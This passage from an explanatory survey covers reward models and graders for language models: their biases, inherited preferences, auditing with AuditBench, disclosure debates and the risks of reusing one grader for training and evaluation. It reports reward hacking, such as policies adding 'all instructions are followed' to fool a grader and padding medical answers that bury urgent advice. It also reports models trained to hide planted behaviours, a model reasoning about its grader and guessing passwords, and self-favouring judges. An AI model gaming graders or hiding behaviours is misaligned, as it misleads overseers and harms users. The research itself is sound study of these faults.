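The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, it gives the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

share in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

The average tau between a reward model and people was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 64 per cent of pairs. Between two reward models it was 0.55, which means they agreed on about 78 per cent. Reward models with good benchmark scores are therefore not interchangeable, even on a question this simple.

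Christian and colleagues suspect that the low ranks for some groups of people come from training for harmlessness. If a group's name appears mostly in offensive outputs that raters rejected, a reward model may learn to give the name itself a low score. They could not check this, partly because developers document their training data poorly.

The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models were not given. Reward models also learn from full replies, so one-word answers are unusual inputs for them. Most importantly, the researchers did not train a policy with these models. A KL penalty or another reward signal could keep a strange preference from reaching users, and if a policy rarely names a group when asked for the greatest thing ever, the reward model will rarely have such an answer to penalize.

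### Preferences older than the human labels

The difference between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, in which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the difference came from the language models that the reward models were built on. They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words concern personal goals, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

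The test used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, and it reversed for questions about the worst thing.

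The same split appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To measure it, the researchers used the idea behind DPO, that the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward. Treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained on some unknown reward, that reward would be

implicit reward = β × log(P under Llama / P under Gemma) + a constant for the prompt

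This formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever write. If Llama gives a junk token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma one in a trillion, the log ratio is 6.9. A word with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.02 has a log ratio of only 3.2, even though users would notice only the second difference. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.84 for the word and almost zero for the junk token.

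By this measure, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama from Gemma, with a score of 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score, −0.39, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and one on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with the same preference pairs and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many pairs. Two reward models from another developer showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because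 their training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to write.

Human labels therefore don't fully determine what a reward model prefers. When the labels provide little information about a choice, such as one between freedom and love, the reward model seems to favor the option that was already more likely under its base model. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers build a reward model on their own base model to improve training, but this may also reinforce preferences that the policy had from the start.

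### What outsiders can find without the scorer

People who can't examine a scorer can still test the released model. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how much such tests can reveal. Researchers planted hidden behaviours, some of them subtle, in 56 language models and trained the models not to confess to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools.

The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under test, an approach that needs no access to that model's weights. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only prompts and answers. Some tools that worked well alone didn't help the agent. Models were also easier to investigate when the researchers had planted the behaviour through artificial documents rather than demonstrations.

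This is encouraging for outsiders who can use only the product, but they can find a behaviour without finding its cause. ChatGPT's users also noticed the goblins. OpenAI connected the goblins to a reward by comparing scores for outputs that users never saw, and users could not have obtained those scores by prompting the finished model.

### What developers have to say about their scorers

Anthropic's system card is more than 200 pages long but describes the training process only briefly. It says that after pretraining, Anthropic trained the model to behave according to a published statement of Claude's values, and that the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks. This suggests that Anthropic still uses human comparisons in training, but the description doesn't mention a reward model or explain how the comparisons are used.

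The card discloses more about what went wrong. Besides the guessed passwords, it reports how often Mythos 5.1 wrote about a grader during training when the prompt hadn't mentioned one. This happened in most of the long programming tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and in about 5 per cent of alignment-related tasks at the end. The card doesn't identify the scorers used in those tasks. It also describes a model that has since been upgraded. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the next version on 9 November.

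Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide some documentation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can meet these transparency duties and includes a standard form for describing a model. Following the code is voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell's summary, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025). Developers who sign it must keep the form up to date for every general-purpose model they distribute in the EU. There is an exception for free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

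The Decoder reports that the form covers a model's design, training methods, data sources and energy use. Developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model, if they request it. A full answer about training methods would include the scorers. But independent researchers can't request the documentation, and a written description wouldn't let them run a scorer on new text the way Christian and colleagues did. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, such as GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.

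### Would disclosure help?

The argument for disclosure is that these faults can be easy to find once someone can query the scorer. Christian and colleagues used one short question to find the low scores for some groups of people. A company could run the same test but may not think to, just as OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Companies' own reports of such faults also come after the fact, and the companies decide what to include.

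Anthropic tried to address the last problem by having Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the system card's alignment section with internal discussions. Claude judged the draft accurate but had reservations about omissions, including two observations similar to an incident in the card. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe those two. This is more scrutiny than a company usually publishes, though the reviewer was Anthropic's own model.

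In its instructions for that review, Anthropic also gave a rare direct explanation of the case against full disclosure. It did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it could not support. Publishing a scorer could do the first two, and outsiders could also search for outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

Releasing a reward model might reveal less than it seems to. In the GPT-4o episode, the flattery came from how several reward signals combined, so researchers who had only the primary reward model might have found that it discouraged flattery and been reassured. They would also have needed the list of signals and their weights. A strange preference in a scorer may never reach users, so publishing the scorer could cause alarm about a fault the product doesn't have.

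Developers could disclose useful facts without releasing the scorer. They could name the base model behind each reward model and say roughly how many preference pairs they trained it on, since both affected the biases Christian and colleagues found. They could also list the reward signals in an update and say which ones are new. If OpenAI had announced in April 2025 that it was now rewarding GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings, outsiders would have had a reason to test for flattery on the first day.

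## Can the same grader be used for training and for evaluation?

Developers can use the same grader for training and evaluation, and some do so on purpose, but the final score then shows how well the policy learned to satisfy the grader, and the policy's answers may be worse than the score suggests. Goodhart's law applies because the score used to measure the policy was also its training target. The score becomes unreliable once training has pushed the policy towards answers that the grader mistakenly rates highly.

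Suppose a grader rates answers accurately out of 10, except that it adds 2 points to any answer that ends by claiming to follow expert guidelines. Training raises the share of the policy's answers that end this way from 10 to 90 per cent. True quality falls from 6.0 to 5.5 because these claims replace useful detail.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
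| The training grader | 6.2 | 7.3 | +1.1 |
| A related grader that adds only 1 point | 6.1 | 6.4 | +0.3 |
| A grader without this fault | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The training grader has the same flaw before and after training. Before training, the flaw raised the average score by only 0.2, so the grader would have measured the policy fairly well. Training increased this error to 1.8. The related grader's scores also rose, although the answers got worse.

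*AdvancedIF* (2025) used the same kind of rubric as a benchmark and as a training reward for following instructions. Early in training, the policy learned to mislead the grader by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The paper reports that fine-tuning the grader and adding two criteria to check for such tricks solved the problem. If the original grader had also been used to test the policy, those claims would probably have raised its test score too.

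There can be good reasons to use the same grader for training and evaluation. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 for both so that a change of grader doesn't disadvantage reinforcement learning in a comparison with other methods. This is a fair test of which method scores best with GPT-4.1, but it doesn't show which one gives patients better advice. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o, with the same instructions, for the reward and for a test of factual questions. The risk of misleading scores is smaller there because the grader only compares each answer with a known one. Even so, the paper warns that a weak grader may accept long, wrong answers.

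### One kind of tool, two fields of research

In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, an October 2025 position paper, Sebastian Gehrmann of Bloomberg argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool. Both take a model's output and return a score that should match human judgment. They share problems, such as favouring length or style, and their developers face the same choices about who should provide labels and how to test the result. Yet separate groups of researchers work on them, often using different names for the same methods.

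Before InstructGPT, researchers trained translation and summarisation models with reinforcement learning, using metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE as rewards. These metrics count the words an output shares with a human-written reference. The models learned to raise these scores with text that wasn't fluent. Metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem. Gehrmann points out that the InstructGPT paper cites none of this work.

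Gehrmann measured the separation between the fields by collecting up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, along with the papers they cited. Fewer than 10 per cent of citations crossed between fields. Nearly 40 per cent of the citations in reward model papers were to other work on rewards or reinforcement learning.

These figures are rough, and Gehrmann advises caution about the exact numbers. The search assigned cited papers to a field by looking for words such as "metric" or "reward" in their titles and abstracts, so it missed some relevant papers. It also found only 76 papers on LLM-as-a-judge, too few to support conclusions about that field.

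Gehrmann also ran two small experiments to show what the fields could learn from each other. One used RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models, in which a scorer must pick the translation that people rated higher. The benchmark's developers had concluded that hard pairs needed more sophisticated methods, but hadn't tested a translation metric. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022. The table shows the percentage of hard pairs that it and the benchmark's two best models judged correctly.

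| Scorer | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi scored highest on translations into Chinese and came within a point of the top score on translations into German. It was well behind on Chinese to English, and its average across the four columns was the lowest, at 68.0 compared with 72.3 for GPT-4o. The experiment shows that a small, specialised metric can match much larger models on some tasks, but not that metrics are better in general.

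The other experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries. Gehrmann gave language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human raters and asked them whether the source article supported each summary. Their answers correlated with the human judgments at about 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on this task.

That metric had an advantage because it had learned from SEAHORSE's training data and may have picked up the raters' quirks. Missing data also limited the test to 7,793 of the 18,330 examples. Gehrmann cites one study that found the opposite and another that agrees, and concludes it is unclear whether prompted graders have caught up with trained metrics. Both experiments used general-purpose models for comparison, so they don't show how a scalar reward model would have done.

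Gehrmann recommends that research on metrics and research on reward models share methods and tests, but opposes merging the fields and warns that "one cannot be used to replace the other". A metric usually measures one narrow quality with a standard definition, so different organisations can compare results. A reward model has to cover many tasks and reflect its developer's policies, such as when to refuse a request. A scorer that agrees with people on ordinary outputs can still fail on rare ones, which training can make common.

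### A different grader may share the same faults

Translation researchers had already studied what happens when the same metric is used for both purposes. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference. They had a model produce 20 Chinese translations of each English text and used a metric to choose the best. When they used a metric called COMET, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but the BLEU score fell from 44.5 to 40.2. BLEU is a crude measure, but a comparison with human ratings also showed that COMET's scores had become distorted.

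Testing with another metric didn't fully solve the problem. Selecting translations with BLEURT, which correlates closely with COMET, also distorted COMET's scores, though less. Interference was milder when a metric was used only to filter the training data. Most metrics then gave the models higher scores, but they differed on which filter was best.

Language models can be related in less obvious ways, for example when one learns from another's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small "student" models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then used the three teachers to judge contests between the students. For each student, they calculated

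leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers both teachers in the contest. The leakage score is the mean for the two students. For example, if each teacher gives its own student 60 per cent of the wins and the other student 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the scores were 23.6 per cent for students built on Mistral 7B and 27.9 per cent for those built on Qwen2.5 14B. With GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero, so the effect doesn't appear with every pair of teachers. The researchers then took the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini and varied how the judges were related to the models that wrote the training answers.

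| Who wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series in the same family, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier identified the right student 82.4 per cent of the time. The students had therefore picked up detectable traits, and style seems to be an important one. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for one pair of teachers from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics questions.

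Students in these experiments imitated a teacher's answers, whereas a training grader supplies only judgments. When Li and colleagues had the teachers label preference pairs for DPO, the score was only 5.2 per cent. They did not test reinforcement learning, which can change a policy much more. The main experiments had no human judgments, so they show that judges rate their own students higher than other judges do, but not which judge is right.

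A grader may also favour a policy from its own family without any training against it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, they compared rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

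All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4 per cent of the other models' answers, but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also ranked its answers highly. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the average bias, so hiding names doesn't make a grader independent. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes have been right about its own answer when the others were wrong.

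*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* could rule out this possibility on programming problems, where tests show whether code works. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in code from unrelated models, though such mistakes were rare because it judged 97 per cent of the tests correctly. Nine of the other eleven judges were less than twice as likely to overlook a failed test in their own code.

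### How HealthBench became a reward

HealthBench combines a grader's verdicts into a score using the same weighted sum as a rubric reward, so developers can train on its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria without changing them.

Several research teams have used the same grader for training and evaluation, keeping some conversations for testing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for evaluation. *MetaRubric* (2026) sets aside the benchmark's Hard subset for evaluation and trains on the rest. Splitting the data stops a policy from memorising the test conversations, but the policy can still learn habits that suit the grader or the way the criteria are written, and those habits may also raise its test score.

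*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. Its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained with a weighted sum of medical criteria from one dataset, then tested on HealthBench with a different grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on its consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The consensus criteria are ones that doctors agreed on, and they cover matters such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

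The same grader produced both results, so the difference came from the criteria. After training, the policy's answers were about four times as long. They earned points for extra advice but made the important decision hard to find. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case. Giving credit only when an answer met a whole group of related criteria raised the consensus score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

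The consensus criteria worked as a check because the policy hadn't trained on them. *RubricsTree* (2026) argues that they are also well suited to training because they are clear and doctors agree on them. A developer who trains on them will need a different check.

Changing the grader makes results harder to compare. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B in place of HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1. The score for gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published figure on the full benchmark and 11.6 points higher on the Hard subset, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Because the differences go in both directions, no single correction can fix them. Developers who want an independent grader therefore also have to use it to score the untrained policy and any rival models.

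### Independent checks

Developers can check a trained policy in several ways, and each detects different problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A grader from another model family, using the same rubric | Mistakes specific to the training grader | Mistakes the graders share, and faults the rubric leaves out |
| Graders with no rubric | Faults the rubric leaves out | Tastes that language models share |
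| People | Faults that language models overlook | Rare faults in a small sample, and persuasive errors |
| Tests with known answers | Lost knowledge or reasoning ability | Poor judgment, tone or clarity in open-ended answers |

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained policies on medical and scientific questions and tested them with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

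The panel was much less useful for finding faults in the rubric. When its three models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the answer from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b over the untrained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained policy's answer on 78.4 per cent. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on correctness or on leaving something out.

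Graders without a rubric can also disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such graders compared scientific answers from a model before and after training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2 per cent of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 90.3 per cent. A developer who had used only one grader would have been confident in whichever result it gave.

A grader used only for evaluation may still be related to the training grader. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-OSS-120B for evaluation, but half of their main comparisons used GPT-OSS-20B as the training grader. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) avoids this by training a Qwen policy with a Qwen grader and evaluating it with Claude Opus 4.7. Even unrelated graders can share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues found that their policies' deceptive answers also received high scores from GPT-4.1.

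A second grader can confirm a gain as well as expose a false one. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved an agent's prompt using graders from one family, then re-scored 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's scores showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original graders. One of the researchers also labelled 48 examples without seeing the original graders' decisions. The original grader for factual support agreed with 80 per cent of the labels, and most of its mistakes came from being too lenient.

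Human checks are usually small because they take a lot of work. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated 150 responses for harm. The grader agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 versus 0.807, where 1 is perfect agreement). It tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than they did, so the paper relies on its ratings to track changes during training but not to measure the absolute level of harm.

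Human ratings can also stop being an independent check when they are used in training, as they did when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to reward GPT-4o and to judge the update. Gehrmann cites a study in which reinforcement learning led to errors that people found harder to detect.

Tests with known answers don't depend on a grader's judgment, but they cover only part of what users need. The 4-billion-parameter policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost more than half of its score on the consensus criteria, yet its score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, fell only from 65.2 to 62.6. The policy retained most of its medical knowledge, but MedQA couldn't detect that it was burying urgent advice.

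Any of these checks becomes less independent when developers use it to choose between policies. If they save 50 versions of a policy and release the one that a held-out grader scores highest, they are doing best-of-n sampling with whole policies instead of single answers. Part of the winner's score may come from the grader's mistakes, so the final measurement should come from an evaluator that wasn't used to make the choice.
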